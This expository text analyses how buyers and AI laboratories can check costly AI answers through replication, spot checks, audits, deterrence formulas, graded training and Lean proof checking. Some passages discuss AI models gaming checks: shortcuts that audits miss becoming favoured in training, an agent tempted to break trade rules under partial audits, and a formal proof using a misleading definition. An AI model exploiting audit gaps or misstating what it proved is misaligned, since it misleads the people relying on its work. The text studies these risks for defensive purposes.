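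Researchers whose work fails to replicate often say the second team made a mistake, and sometimes they are right. A replication can also fail by chance. The cancer project chose its sample sizes so that an effect as large as the original would come out significant at least 80% of the time. Even if every original result had been accurate, up to one replication in five could have failed. If the true effect was only half as large as reported, the chance of success drops from 80% to about 29%.

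Suppose that half of all published findings are real, and that a false one has a 2.5% chance of passing a replication by luck. The chance that a finding is real then depends on the outcome and on how much the original exaggerated:

| Real effects are... | Chance the finding is real after a success | Chance the finding is real after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| As large as reported | 97% | 17% |
| Half as large as reported | 92% | 42% |

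A successful replication is strong evidence in both rows. A failed replication is much weaker evidence when the original study overstated the effect, which the published record suggests is usually the case. A larger sample would fix this but costs more.

But bad luck cannot explain the whole result in cancer biology. Errington and colleagues calculate that about 87% of the replications should have been significant in the right direction if the original effects had been accurate, and only 43% were. The nonsignificant results looked much as they would if no effect existed. Many of the effects were therefore either absent or far smaller than reported, either of which would disappoint a company hoping to develop a treatment.

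Replicators also make ordinary mistakes. In Brazil, 95% of the replications departed from the agreed plan in some way, and a committee that had not seen the results excluded 53 of the 143 as invalid. Later, while reviewing the outcomes with the laboratories, the organizers found mistakes in their own compiled data that an earlier check had missed, and they had to revise the data for 26 replications (18%). Several laboratories repeated each experiment, and their results tended to agree with each other more than with the original, which suggests that some of the problems were in the published work. A single replication could not have shown whether a disagreement came from the original experiment or the replication.

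Most attention has gone to false findings that look true, but a field can also discard true ones. In *Is preclinical research in cancer biology reproducible enough?*, Kane and Kimmelman (2021) compare early cancer research to a diagnostic machine that selects which ideas go on to trials in patients. Results from the cancer project suggest that too many of the selected findings do not hold up, but Kane and Kimmelman say nobody knows enough about what happens to real effects. A stricter test that removed most of the false findings could still do more harm than good if it also removed a good drug.

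Arguments about whether a replication was fair are easier to settle beforehand. A journal peer reviewed and accepted the cancer project's plans before any laboratory work began. In one case, the team could not obtain all the original cell lines from Ewing's sarcoma, a bone cancer, so it proposed others of the same type, and the reviewers did not object. After the replication found no significant effect, reviewers pointed to the different cells as the likely reason and asked the team to call its result inconclusive. The team declined because nobody had tested that explanation. A company that buys AI answers will meet the same reaction from whoever produced them, so it should get agreement on what counts as a failed check before anyone runs it.

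### Choosing what to redo

Since no one can afford to replicate everything, researchers have looked for cheap ways to pick the studies that most need replicating, such as asking other scientists. Before the Brazilian experiments began, 70 researchers each read summaries of 20 experiments and estimated the chance that each experiment would replicate. Their estimates were too optimistic overall, but they correlated moderately (0.46) with how strongly the replications supported the original result. Such estimates are more useful for ranking studies than for deciding whether to trust any one of them.

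Of those researchers, 57 also traded in prediction markets, where people bet on an outcome and the price serves as a forecast. Each received $50 in vouchers to bet with, which comes to less than $50 per experiment. Fanelli, Tan and colleagues (2025) note in *A metric of knowledge as information compression reflects reproducibility predictions* that most successful forecasts of this kind have come from pooling many experts' ratings, and that little is known about how the experts arrive at them.

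University rank and journal prestige did not predict which Brazilian experiments would replicate, and papers whose senior author published a lot did slightly worse than others. So few experiments replicated that any of these patterns could be chance, but they give a buyer little reason to trust an answer just because it comes from a famous laboratory.

*Deciding What to Replicate* (Isager and colleagues) proposes weighing both how uncertain a claim is and how valuable it would be to know the truth. Suppose one finding is 60% likely to be wrong and a company plans to spend $50,000 on it, while another is 20% likely to be wrong and will attract $5 million. The expected losses are $30,000 for the first and $1 million for the second. A $53,000 replication makes sense only for the second, even though the first is three times as likely to be wrong.

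In *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science*, Lewandowsky and Oberauer (2020) favor publishing first and replicating only the findings that attract interest. Most papers have little influence, so checking all of them before publication would spend money on claims nobody would use. Errington and colleagues similarly argue for concentrating on the small share of research that shapes later work and spending. The weakness of this approach is delay, since interest can grow in months and a replication that takes four years may arrive after others have built on a mistaken finding.

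Waiting to check an AI answer until someone wants to use it suits a large batch better than a single purchase. When OpenAI released papers on 372 mathematics problems at once, most of them could safely wait for an expert reader. The freight company orders a timetable to run next month, so it wants to use the answer from the start.

Cost often decides which experiments are replicated. The cancer project dropped some workable experiments to finish others that were further along, and the Brazilian project accepted only inexpensive ones. These choices are sensible, but the results may not apply to the difficult experiments that were left out.

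### AI systems as reviewers and replicators

AI systems might take over both peer review and replication. A weaker form of replication is to rerun an author's code on the original data and check whether it produces the published numbers. In *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility in Quantitative Social Science*, Brodeur and colleagues (2025) gave this work to three kinds of team: people without AI, people with AI assistance, and people who did little more than guide an AI system. The first two kinds reproduced results about equally often, and the AI-led teams did much worse. The people working without AI also found the most major errors. The best AI systems are now far better than those available then, so the result is a poor guide to what an AI-led team could do today. The comparison is worth repeating with each new generation of models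 because it measures the errors found as well as the hours saved.

Ma also reports weak results from more recent benchmarks. AI systems missed too many significant errors in whole manuscripts to serve as a filter, and they did poorly at checking papers against the accompanying data and code. The linked chart Ma proposes for each paper is meant to help AI checkers as well as human readers.

Ma cites a report in *Nature* that AI had generated 21% of the reviews for a major AI conference. If the authors used similar models to write the papers, the reviewing models may well miss the same errors in reasoning that the writing models missed.

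AI-written research is also harder to repeat than it needs to be. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined what a reviewer could inspect for 24 systems that automate some part of research. Code was available for 83% of them, but only 38% had released the records needed to reproduce a run, such as a log of what the system did or the random seeds, which fix a program's random choices. Nine of the systems worked in a closed loop, choosing their next experiment from the results of the last. Seven of these had no outside test of whether the results were right, and for an eighth the only assurance came from its own authors. The ninth, a materials science system that predates today's language models, had an external check built into its loop.

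AI has also increased how much reviewers have to read. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, adopted experimental rules for its 2027 meeting because AI had made it much easier to write a paper on an important problem without understanding it. The rules, explained in the program committee's *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), limit each author to five submissions and require a video in which an author explains the work. Submissions are public and carry their authors' names. Even with these limits, the conference's public list showed 1,665 submissions in November 2026. Two six-hour reviews of each would take about 20,000 hours in total, and a difficult proof can take much longer than six hours to read.

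Requiring authors to explain their proof in a video shifts some of the work of checking to them. The video is quick to make for someone who understands the proof and hard for someone who doesn't, and a reviewer can watch it before deciding whether to read on. It tests whether the author understands the argument, but an author can explain a false proof clearly and in good faith, so reviewers still have to check whether the proof is correct.

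### Rerunning a model

Many of the obstacles that slowed the cancer project disappear when software does the work. Nobody has to ask a former colleague for a plasmid or wait for mice to develop tumors. If the operator keeps the instructions, the data, the model version and a full log, another team can repeat the run the same day. Storing these records costs almost nothing compared with a $5,000 answer. A buyer should insist on them in the contract, because they may be impossible to recover later.

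Rerunning a $5,000 answer costs about another $5,000, or more if the first success came after several failures. That is close to the $7,100 that the freight company should spend on experts to check its network plan. Prices will fall, but the company can't wait a year for a cheaper rerun.

The bigger limitation is that a rerun can catch only some errors. Errington and colleagues distinguish repeating the same analysis on the same data, trying a different reasonable analysis on that data, and collecting new data. Only the last is replication. Running the same model on the same question is closest to the first.

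Suppose the company asks for the smallest number of trucks that can serve all its customers, and the model gets such questions wrong 20% of the time. Half of the errors are random slips that differ from run to run. In the other half, the model misreads the customer data in the same way every time. If two runs give the same number, there is still a 12% chance that it is wrong. If the company runs the model a hundred times and takes the most common answer, the chance is about 10%, and further runs will not reduce it because the model will repeat the same misreadings.

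Science has the same problem in a milder form. Errington and colleagues warn that a flaw in an experiment's design can carry over into every replication, so a result can replicate perfectly and still be wrong. But a second laboratory has different people, equipment and habits, and some of these differences expose mistakes by accident. Two runs of one model differ only in their random choices, so to get the same benefit the buyer has to introduce differences on purpose, such as a model from another company, a different method or new data.

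Many expensive answers can't be compared in this way. Two good plans for a delivery network may look nothing alike, so a difference between them doesn't mean either is faulty. The company can instead run one plan in a single region for a few weeks, which tests it against new data as a replication would.

It can also repeat only the calculations that the whole plan depends on. The cancer project likewise selected an average of 3.6 experiments from each paper, favoring those that supported the main conclusion.

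## Spot checks on part of one answer and on a fraction of many

When a full check costs too much, a buyer can check a sample. An expert might examine some of the claims in one network plan, or a few complete plans from a large batch. The buyer can use probability theory to work out how much either kind of spot check can miss.

### The chance of missing every error

Suppose the freight company's network plan rests on 200 claims, such as driving times, customers' opening hours and truck capacities, and two of them are false. An expert checks 20 claims at random. The chance that the first one is true is 198/200. If it is, the chance that the second is true is 197/199, and so on. Multiplying all twenty fractions gives 0.81, so she has an 81% chance of finding nothing wrong.

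For an answer with n claims, of which f are false, the chance that checking b of them misses every error is

(n − f)/n × (n − f − 1)/(n − 1) × … × (n − f − b + 1)/(n − b + 1)

If b is small compared with n, each of these b fractions is close to 1 − f/n, and their product is close to e^(−bf/n). For the network plan this gives 0.82. The quantity bf/n is the average number of false claims in the sample. To bring the miss rate down to 5%, the sample must contain about three false claims on average.

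A small random sample will probably miss the errors when the whole answer contains only one or two. If an expert checks b of an answer's n claims at random, the chance of missing a single error is 1 − b/n, so the expert has to check 90% of the claims to have a 90% chance of finding it. Random sampling therefore saves the expert almost no work on a proof that is sound except for one fatal step.

The cost of lowering the miss rate also depends on the answer's length. At $50 per check, halving the miss rate for the 200-claim plan takes 59 checks and costs about $3,000, three times the price assumed in the budget model. Halving it for a plan twice as long with the same two errors would cost about twice as much.

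These figures assume that the expert recognizes every false claim she examines. The *British Medical Journal*'s reviewers noticed only 29% of the major errors in their test papers. An expert who skimmed all 200 claims and caught errors at that rate would miss both errors half the time. If she instead checked 100 random claims carefully enough to recognize any error among them, she would miss both only 25% of the time.

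### Why a pass means less for a longer answer

A buyer whose answer has passed a spot check wants to know how likely it is to be sound. If p is the chance that the answer was sound before the check, q is the miss rate and there are no false alarms, the earlier formula for the share of passing answers that are right simplifies to

p / [p + (1 − p)q]

Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, tested this formula on documents they assembled from FEVEROUS, a collection of factual claims that people have already labeled as supported or unsupported. Half of the documents were sound, and the rest contained a fixed number of bad claims. The simulated checker examined a random sample and never made a mistake. With two bad claims in each unsound document, the results were:

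| Claims in the document | Chance that an unsound document passes 5 checks | Chance that a passing document is sound | Checks needed for 80% confidence | Checks needed for 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 82% | 5 | 7 |
| 80 | 88% | 53% | 40 | 53 |

The buyer started with even odds and knows little more after five checks on an 80-claim document. The share of all documents that passed rose from 61% to 94% as the documents grew longer. A manager who watched only the pass rate would think quality had improved.

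A fixed-size spot check loses much less reliability on longer documents when the number of errors grows with length. When a fifth of the claims in unsound documents were bad, the chance that a passing document was sound fell only from 82% to 76% as length increased from 10 to 80 claims. A small fixed sample is good at exposing careless work but bad at finding a few errors in otherwise good work, which is what a strong AI system is more likely to produce. For such answers, the number of checks has to grow roughly in proportion to length.

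Bańka and Chudziak therefore recommend either scaling the checks with the number of claims or limiting the length of the output. A limit also stops a producer from making a fixed-size check easier to pass by padding the answer with true but irrelevant claims.

They also work out when a buyer should act on an answer that passes. If a sound answer is worth V and an unsound one costs L, the buyer should accept a passing answer when the chance that it is sound is at least L/(V + L). Suppose a sound network plan would save the freight company $100,000 and a wrong one would cost it $1 million. The company then needs to be at least 91% sure. It starts out 80% sure, so the spot check must miss a wrong plan no more than 40% of the time. If a wrong plan has two errors among its 200 claims, the expert has to check 74 of them, for $3,700. More checking may still be worth buying, because the rule only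 determines when acting is better than doing nothing.

### Choosing which claims to check

Random sampling gives every claim the same chance of being checked, but a plan's success may depend on only a few of them. Suppose 20 of the 200 claims could make the network plan fail if false, and errors in the others would cause only minor delays. A random sample of 20 claims has a 10% chance of including any given critical claim, while the expert could check all 20 critical claims for the same money.

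Financial auditors often sample in proportion to value, which makes a $1 million invoice a thousand times as likely to be picked as a $1,000 one. For the network plan, the company could alter one claim at a time, rerun the calculation and see how much the result changes. It could also ask an AI critic to point out suspect steps.

Such methods work only if the claims are chosen well, and checking the chosen claims can't establish that. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) studies filters that decide which items people will review, such as the searches lawyers use to find relevant documents. It proves that labeling only the items a filter selected, however many, can't put a useful limit on how much it wrongly left out, so someone has to sample the discarded items too.

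This sampling can be expensive. To be 95% confident that fewer than ten of the other 180 claims are false, the expert would have to check 46 of them and find no errors. A company with less money could check the 20 critical claims and a few of the others at random. If one of the random claims was false and important, the company would know that its list of critical claims was incomplete.

### Rewriting an answer so that errors spread

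A single error is hard to find by sampling because it is in only one place. Freivalds' test for matrix products avoids this problem by combining all the entries. Computer scientists have extended this idea to proofs. In a *probabilistically checkable proof*, the writer restates a proof in a form that a checker can test by reading a few randomly chosen symbols.

Polynomials can spread an error in this way. Suppose a message consists of 100 numbers. Exactly one polynomial of degree 99 or less takes those numbers as its values at the points 1 to 100. The writer sends the polynomial's values at 10,000 points. Two different polynomials of this degree agree at no more than 99 points, so changing even one of the original numbers changes at least 9,901 of the values sent. Comparing two different messages, encoded this way, at one random point therefore reveals a difference at least 99% of the time.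 A checkable proof encodes its steps in a similar way, and the checker tests whether a few values fit together as the rules of proof require.

In 1992 Sanjeev Arora and several colleagues proved that any proof a computer can check step by step can be written so that a checker needs to read only a fixed number of bits, however long the proof is. A correct proof always passes. If no valid proof of the given length exists, anything the writer offers fails at least half the time, and each additional test at least halves the chance that it passes every test.

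The method has little practical use for most answers that are expensive to produce. The writer has to start from a complete formal proof, and a computer can usually check every step of that proof directly with less computation than rewriting it would take. Rewriting makes more sense when the checker has far less computing power than the producer, or when many people need to check the same result. Some cryptocurrencies use methods derived from this one for that reason, although producing such a proof takes far more computation than the calculation it certifies. For a network plan, a formal proof also can't establish whether a customer will open the gate at six in the morning.

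A buyer can still ask for answers with cross-checks built in. Double-entry bookkeeping records every transaction in two accounts, so a slip in one entry makes the totals disagree. The company could require the answer to total driving hours twice, once by route and once by driver. A mistyped driving time on one route would then make the two totals disagree, though a false assumption that affects both calculations would not.

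### Auditing a few answers out of many

Now suppose the company buys many plans and has experts audit a random sample of them in full. If a share e of all the plans is wrong, the chance that N audits all find nothing is (1 − e)^N. For 30 audits, this chance is 5% when e is about 9.5%. So if 30 audits all find nothing, the company can say with 95% confidence that no more than about 9.5% of such plans are wrong.

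| Audits, all clean | Highest error rate at 95% confidence | Cost of producing the audited answers at $5,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | $150,000 |
| 59 | 5% | $295,000 |
| 299 | 1% | $1.5 million |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | $15 million |

If one of the 30 audits finds a wrong plan, the limit rises from 9.5% to about 15%. The costs in the table don't include the audits. If the company spends $7,100 on each audit, which is the best budget for checking a network plan, 299 audits would add $2.1 million. The company would also need 299 similar plans from the same model, which may be out of date before the company has bought that many.

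A clean audit is weak evidence about any particular plan that nobody checked. If the company buys 1,000 plans and audits 30, as many as 92 of the remaining 970 could be wrong without contradicting the result. When each wrong plan would cost $1 million, sampling can't replace checking every plan. Sampling is better suited to large batches of low-stakes answers, or to deciding whether a supplier is good enough to keep.

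*Pin and Replay, or Refuse* (Terranova and Zhang, 2026) uses the same formula in software that updates genome annotations, the labels that describe what each protein does. To save computation, the program reruns only the comparisons that a new database release could affect, then audits 299 random records against a full run. If at least 1% of the records are wrong, the audit has at most a 5% chance of missing them all. But if only one record in 5,000 is wrong, the audit alone has a 94% chance of missing it.

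They also warn that the limit doesn't hold if someone chooses the faults after learning which records the audit will examine. By default, their program starts its random choices from the same number each time, so repeating an update with the records in the same order audits the same records again. A buyer should draw a new sample each time, and only after the answers have arrived.

### How many audits deter cheating

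Audits can also change how a producer behaves. A few of them may then protect answers that nobody checks.

Suppose a contractor supplies the network plans and could save $4,000 on each by skipping the final simulation. If an audit catches this, the contractor loses the saving and pays a $36,000 penalty. Write g for the gain from cheating, F for the penalty and a for the chance of an audit. Cheating then earns, on average,

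(1 − a)g − aF

This is zero or less when a is at least g/(g + F). For the contractor, that is 4,000/40,000, so auditing one plan in ten is enough.

The formula assumes that an audit always detects cheating. If audits catch only half of the skipped simulations, the company has to audit one plan in five. A smaller penalty also raises the required rate. If the contract caps the penalty at $4,000, the company has to audit half of the plans even if audits are perfect. Under that cap, if audits caught only 40% of skipped simulations, even auditing every plan would not deter the contractor.

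For a penalty to work, the contractor must also know that it is cheating. A penalty gives it a reason to run the simulation, but can at best encourage more care against mistakes that it doesn't know about.

### What audits did on roads and in factories

One of the best tests of deterrence is *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007), which studied 608 Indonesian villages that were about to surface a dirt road with government money. The projects cost about $8,900 on average, and a village normally had a 4% chance of a government audit. Before construction began, Olken had officials tell a randomly chosen group of villages that auditors would certainly come and would read their findings aloud at a public meeting.

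Olken measured theft by sending engineers to dig ten holes at random places in each finished road and estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. Other surveyors collected local prices and wages. Olken also built four short test roads to measure how much material is lost during honest construction. The difference between what a village said it had spent and what the road should have cost averaged about 24%.

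Guaranteeing an audit reduced missing spending by about eight percentage points, or roughly $700 a village. Almost 20% of the money was still missing in the audited villages, although under the deterrence formula a 100% audit rate should stop all theft, however small the penalty. The auditors mostly found procedural faults and rarely had evidence that could prove a crime, and prosecutions were rare in any case. Officials in audited villages also gave more of the project's jobs to their relatives, which suggests that some switched to a form of corruption that was harder to punish.

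Auditors can be dishonest too. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues report in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that auditors recorded 7% of plants as over the limit for particulate matter, when 59% were. Many audits sold for less than it cost to take the readings, so some auditors probably didn't take them all.

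In a two-year trial with 473 plants, Duflo and colleagues (2013) changed the auditing arrangement for half of them. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent independent engineers to repeat a random 20% of the readings without warning. In the second year they also tied the auditors' pay to accuracy. Auditors became 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The plants, which now faced more honest reports, cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations. Some auditors worked under both arrangements at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest people.

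Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so we can't tell from the trial how much the 20% rechecks achieved alone. A company that buys AI answers can copy all of the changes cheaply. It can choose and pay the expert who checks an answer, instead of leaving that to the supplier, and have a second expert repeat a few of the checks.

More audits do not always help. In another experiment in Gujarat, with a sample of 960 plants (J-PAL, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*), the regulator doubled its inspections of some plants and assigned the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*). When the regulator used its own judgment, it visited half of the plants less than once a year and might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. Duflo and colleagues estimate from a model of its decisions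 that these targeted inspections cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, even though the regulator had poor information about the plants.

Checking a random sample of answers gives the fairest estimate of the error rate, while checking suspicious answers prevents more harm. A buyer who does both needs to keep the results separate, because the error rate among suspicious answers will be higher than the rate among all answers.

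### Checking every record in a clinical trial

Clinical trials have gone furthest toward checking everything. In source data verification, a monitor compares the data a trial has recorded about a patient with the original hospital notes. *Source Data Verification (SDV) quality in clinical research* reports estimates that this work accounts for 25% to 40% of a trial's cost.

Checking a fraction of a trial's data against the original records can change little. The I-SPY COVID trial, which tested drugs on 1,111 patients with severe COVID-19, relied on a short daily checklist and central monitoring, but one of its funders later demanded this verification too. Abbasi, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Systematic data capture reduces the need for source data verification* that monitors checked 23% of the forms and changed 1,234 of 340,532 entries, or 0.36%. They added two adverse events and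 moved the recovery dates of nine patients, but none of the trial's conclusions changed. The work took 61,073 hours and cost $6.1 million, or about $4,900 for each corrected entry. Verification might find more in a trial that collected its data less carefully.

*The Value of Source Data Verification in a Cancer Clinical Trial* (Tudur Smith, Stocken and colleagues, 2012) compares a trial's results before and after monitors verified the important data on all 533 patients. The monitors found 29 deaths missing from the original data, but the estimated effect of treatment on survival stayed the same. Survival results based on the national register of deaths were almost identical. The monitors failed to notice four ineligible patients.

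Verification mattered more where the outcome required judgment. The treatment appeared to multiply the odds of tumor shrinkage by 2.45 in the original data, but by only 1.67 after verification. Most of the difference came from scans that appeared in only one of the two datasets. Tudur Smith and colleagues suggest that tracking missing scans, and having a committee read the scans without knowing who received which treatment, could be more efficient than verifying everything.

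Random errors do little harm in a trial because they affect treated and untreated patients alike and largely cancel out. In a proof or an engineering calculation, one error can ruin the result. The trials are therefore a better guide to checking a large dataset than to checking a single chain of reasoning.

Comparing many records at once can also reveal fraud. Tudur Smith and colleagues cite a stroke trial in which one hospital invented data on 438 patients. Monitors who visited the hospital did not notice, but a central comparison of the data exposed the fraud. A company with hundreds of AI answers could compare them for suspicious patterns, such as simulation results that vary less than real traffic would.

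### Whether penalties work on a model

A village official who steals may lose money and reputation, but an AI model has neither. A penalty can affect the model only by changing its training, appearing in its instructions, or leading its owner to withdraw it. The company that sells the model can lose money, so a contract with audits and penalties can deter the company from running fewer attempts than it promised, just as such a contract deters the contractor from skipping a simulation.

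The deterrence formula can apply in training, because reinforcement learning makes a behavior more common when its average reward is higher. If a shortcut earns an extra reward g when nobody checks and a penalty F when an audit catches it, it stops raising the average reward at the same audit rate, g/(g + F). At an audit rate of 10%, the penalty must be nine times the gain, and at 1% it must be 99 times. A trainer can set a penalty that large, since it is only a number. But the model must take the shortcut and be caught often enough to learn from the penalty, and very large, rare penalties can make training unstable. Audits that miss some kinds of shortcut will teach the model to prefer those kinds.

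Instructions that mention audits may have less effect. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, had one agent built on GPT-4.1 propose trades to another, which audited 30% of them. The proposing agent's instructions set a reward for an approved trade and a penalty for a caught violation. With a reward of 2 and a penalty of 1, only 0.4% of approved trades broke the rules. Checking one random claim in each audited proposal worked about as well as checking all four. They conclude that the threat of spot checks disciplined the agent.

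Their numbers don't support that conclusion. With a reward of 2 and a penalty of 1, audits deter cheating only if they catch at least 67% of it, and auditing 30% of proposals can't catch that much. An agent that responded to these incentives would have cheated. Violations were also below 1% without audits. The agent may simply have had little tendency to cheat, in which case the experiment can't show whether audits would restrain an agent more inclined to cheat.

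### The price of grading every training attempt

Checking during training is harder to afford than checking answers for sale, because a model learns from a great many attempts. Suppose a laboratory trains a model on 10,000 attempts that cost $5,000 each, and an expert grades each one in 10 hours for $1,000. Generating the attempts costs $50 million, and grading them adds $10 million, or 20%.

A laboratory that can spend $50 million on attempts can probably pay another $10 million to have them graded, but the grading also takes 100,000 hours of expert time, a year's work for about 50 people. In a field with 20 qualified experts, all of them would have to grade full-time for two and a half years. Grading a fifth of the attempts would cut the work to 20,000 hours and the added cost to 4% of the cost of the attempts. The laboratory would then have to decide which attempts to grade and what the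 model should learn from the rest.

### Deciding when to pay for a grade

Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, studied the decision in its simplest form. An agent repeatedly chooses among several slot machines with unknown average payouts. It receives every payout but sees the amount only if it pays a fee. The best plan is to pay for a while and then stop for good. If seeing the amount isn't worth the fee now, it will be worth even less in the next round, because the agent will have learned nothing new and will have fewer rounds left to use the information.

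An agent that values each observation separately stops paying for them too early, because one more observation rarely changes which machine looks best. Krueger and colleagues proposed estimating how many observations it would take to change the agent's choice. The agent keeps paying while the cost of that many observations is small compared with the loss it expects from committing to the machine that currently looks best.

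Fees also make learning slower. An agent's regret is what it loses, including fees, compared with always choosing the best machine. Without fees, the worst-case regret over n rounds grows with n^(1/2), but when each look costs money, it grows with n^(2/3). If the number of rounds rises 1,000-fold, regret rises about 32-fold without fees and 100-fold with them. An agent normally loses little by comparing two machines with almost equal payouts, since the worse one pays nearly as much, but with a fee every comparison is expensive.

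In tasks with several steps, some grades are never worth requesting. Every game of chess starts from the same position, so knowing how good that position is can't improve anyone's play. For the same reason, an expert who grades network plans should skip the parts that are identical in every attempt. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) went on to treat requesting a grade as one of the actions an agent can plan ahead.

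Later work separates the task from the supervision. In an example from *Beyond Optimism* (2024), an agent can press a button to see its rewards, but it loses points for doing so. The best behavior is to reach the goal without pressing the button, but the agent has to press it first to learn where the goal is. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that when a human supervisor leaves the room, the agent no longer sees its reward but its task has not changed. Some rewards may stay hidden forever, no matter how much is spent on grading. In one example, a path leads to either a snake or a treasure chest, and the agent can never see which.

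A laboratory should be cautious about applying the advice to stop paying. The slot machines' average payouts never change, but a language model changes as it learns and may start making new kinds of mistakes. The laboratory can reduce its grading as the model improves, but it should keep grading a small random sample.

### Choosing which attempts to grade

Careful selection can make a small number of grades go a long way. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, trained language models on mathematics problems while limiting how many correct answers the training could use. For the other problems, the usual substitute was the model's own majority vote. The table gives average scores on six sets of test problems for Qwen3-8B, the largest model they trained:

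| What the training used | Average score |
|---|---|
| No further training | 25.4 |
| Majority votes for every problem | 36.5 |
| Correct answers for a random 20%, majority votes for the rest | 35.5 |
| Correct answers for a chosen 20%, reliable votes kept, other problems dropped | 43.6 |
| Correct answers for every problem | 44.6 |

Training on majority votes helped at first and then made the model worse. When a wrong answer won the vote, training made that answer more common, so later votes were even less accurate. Supplying correct answers for a random 20% of problems did not prevent this. Wang and colleagues found that random selection worked better when they trained only on the selected problems.

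Their own method uses two small classifiers, which learn as correct answers come in. One estimates whether the majority vote is right. If it probably is, the model trains on the vote, which saves the cost of a label. For the remaining problems, the other classifier estimates how much the correct answer would change what the model learns. The method buys correct answers for the problems with the largest expected change and discards the other problems. *DE-Venus* (2026), a framework for training with few verified answers, similarly lets a trainer drop a doubtful label, give it less weight or correct it.

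The savings may be smaller for expensive answers. A mathematics problem with one correct answer needs only one label, and a computer can grade any number of attempts against that label. If the laboratory's 10,000 attempts were eight attempts at each of 1,250 such problems, 1,250 labels would be enough, though finding an answer may take an expert longer than checking one. Network plans have no single correct answer, so an expert has to grade each attempt separately.

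Experts also make mistakes, and researchers disagree about how much these harm training. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analyzed a simplified model of training with an unreliable checker. The outcome depends on J, which is one minus the sum of two rates: the share of wrong answers the checker passes and the share of right answers it rejects. If J is positive, mistakes mainly slow learning, but if it is negative, wrong answers become more common until they dominate. An expert who passed 71% of wrong answers and rejected 20% of right ones would have a J of 0.09, so the AI would still improve, but slowly.

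*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports a worse outcome from noisy labels. Performance on a set of hard competition problems began to collapse after 400 training steps, while a model trained on clean labels kept improving. Five training algorithms more advanced than the basic one did no better.

The two results are compatible if it matters whether a checker repeats the same mistakes. A checker that makes random mistakes will still reward right answers more often than wrong ones over many attempts at the same problem. A wrong label in an answer key penalizes every right answer to that problem and rewards the same wrong answer each time, so J is negative for that problem even if it is positive on average. An expert with a mistaken belief about truck capacities would have the same effect on every plan that depends on them. A laboratory with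 20,000 expert hours might therefore do better to have two experts with different backgrounds grade 1,000 attempts each than to have one expert grade 2,000.

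## Proof checkers and AI critics as aids to experts

Buyers and laboratories often run out of expert hours before money, so they should save those hours for what machines can't check. A proof checker tests the logic of a formal proof, which leaves the expert to decide whether the proof answers the right question. An AI critic can also work on answers that aren't formal proofs. It points to suspected flaws, which the expert examines first.

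### What Lean checks

People and AI systems write both theorems and proofs in Lean. Lean breaks each proof into elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel tests whether every step follows from the rules of logic. Subramanian (2026) explains in *Lean* that users have to trust only this kernel. If the kernel works correctly, it doesn't matter who wrote the proof or how many failed attempts came first. Users can also export a proof and recheck it with a separate program, as Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), notes in *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*.

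An author can still leave gaps. Lean accepts the word "sorry" in place of a proof step, and it lets authors add assumptions. Careful users therefore have Lean list every axiom a theorem depends on, and normally expect only the three standard ones.

The kernel can't check whether a theorem means what the buyer wanted. Suppose the freight company asks for a formal proof that forty trucks can serve all its customers, and the AI system defines "serve" as passing the customer's address at some time of day. The proof may be valid even though the trucks arrive when the shops are shut. Somebody who knows both freight and Lean has to do the statement audit, which compares the definitions with what the company meant.

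Kallel and El Louadi (2026) explain in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* why no program can finish the audit alone. To compare a formal statement with the original question, the program would need the question in formal language too. Someone would then have to check that second translation, and so on until a person judged that a formal sentence matched the intended meaning. They credit the argument to James Fetzer, who made it about computer programs in 1988.

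A mismatch can be very small. One of their examples concerns Flyspeck, the formal proof of Kepler's conjecture about how densely spheres can fill space. A critic noticed that a bound in the argument allowed a different constant for each arrangement of spheres, but the intended theorem needed one constant for all of them. The difference is like that between every truck having a depot and all the trucks sharing the same one.

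### How often experts get the statement wrong

Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) provide the best measurement in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*. They spent ten months writing the main theorems of 50 papers in Lean by hand, without the proofs. People experienced in both mathematics and Lean reviewed every statement. The team then ran three rounds in which AI models looked for errors.

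In 11 of the 50 statements (22%), the models found mistakes that the human reviewers had missed. For another seven, the fault was in the published paper, which had left out an assumption. One theorem gave an upper limit that included the logarithm of a number that could equal one. The logarithm of one is zero, so the theorem would then require a positive probability to be zero or less. Nearly all of these errors were trivial to fix. The team confirmed the models' findings by hand, corrected its statements before release and has found no more mistakes since.

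A larger collection, FormalConjectures, had 3,604 statements by October 2026 and had already needed 511 corrections.

These results qualify Kallel and El Louadi's argument. A person has to make the final judgment, but a model can find most of the reasons to doubt a statement. Browning and colleagues told the models to test special cases and look for a simple proof or disproof. If a model can disprove in minutes the translated version of a theorem from a leading journal, the translation is probably wrong.

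### The dispute over Connes's conjecture

On August 1, 2026, OpenAI published ten results, each with a complete Lean proof. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the tokens for all ten solutions cost about $2,000 in total.

Kallel and El Louadi measured how much people still had to read. The proofs came to 20.6 MB and the statements to 55.6 KB, so auditing the statements meant reading about a quarter of 1% of the material. But the statements used 218 local definitions, which the model had written for them instead of using those in Mathlib, Lean's community library. The auditor has to check local definitions alone, whereas many mathematicians have already examined Mathlib's. One result about the difficulty of a problem used in cryptography came with 40 local definitions, including its own version of the class NP.

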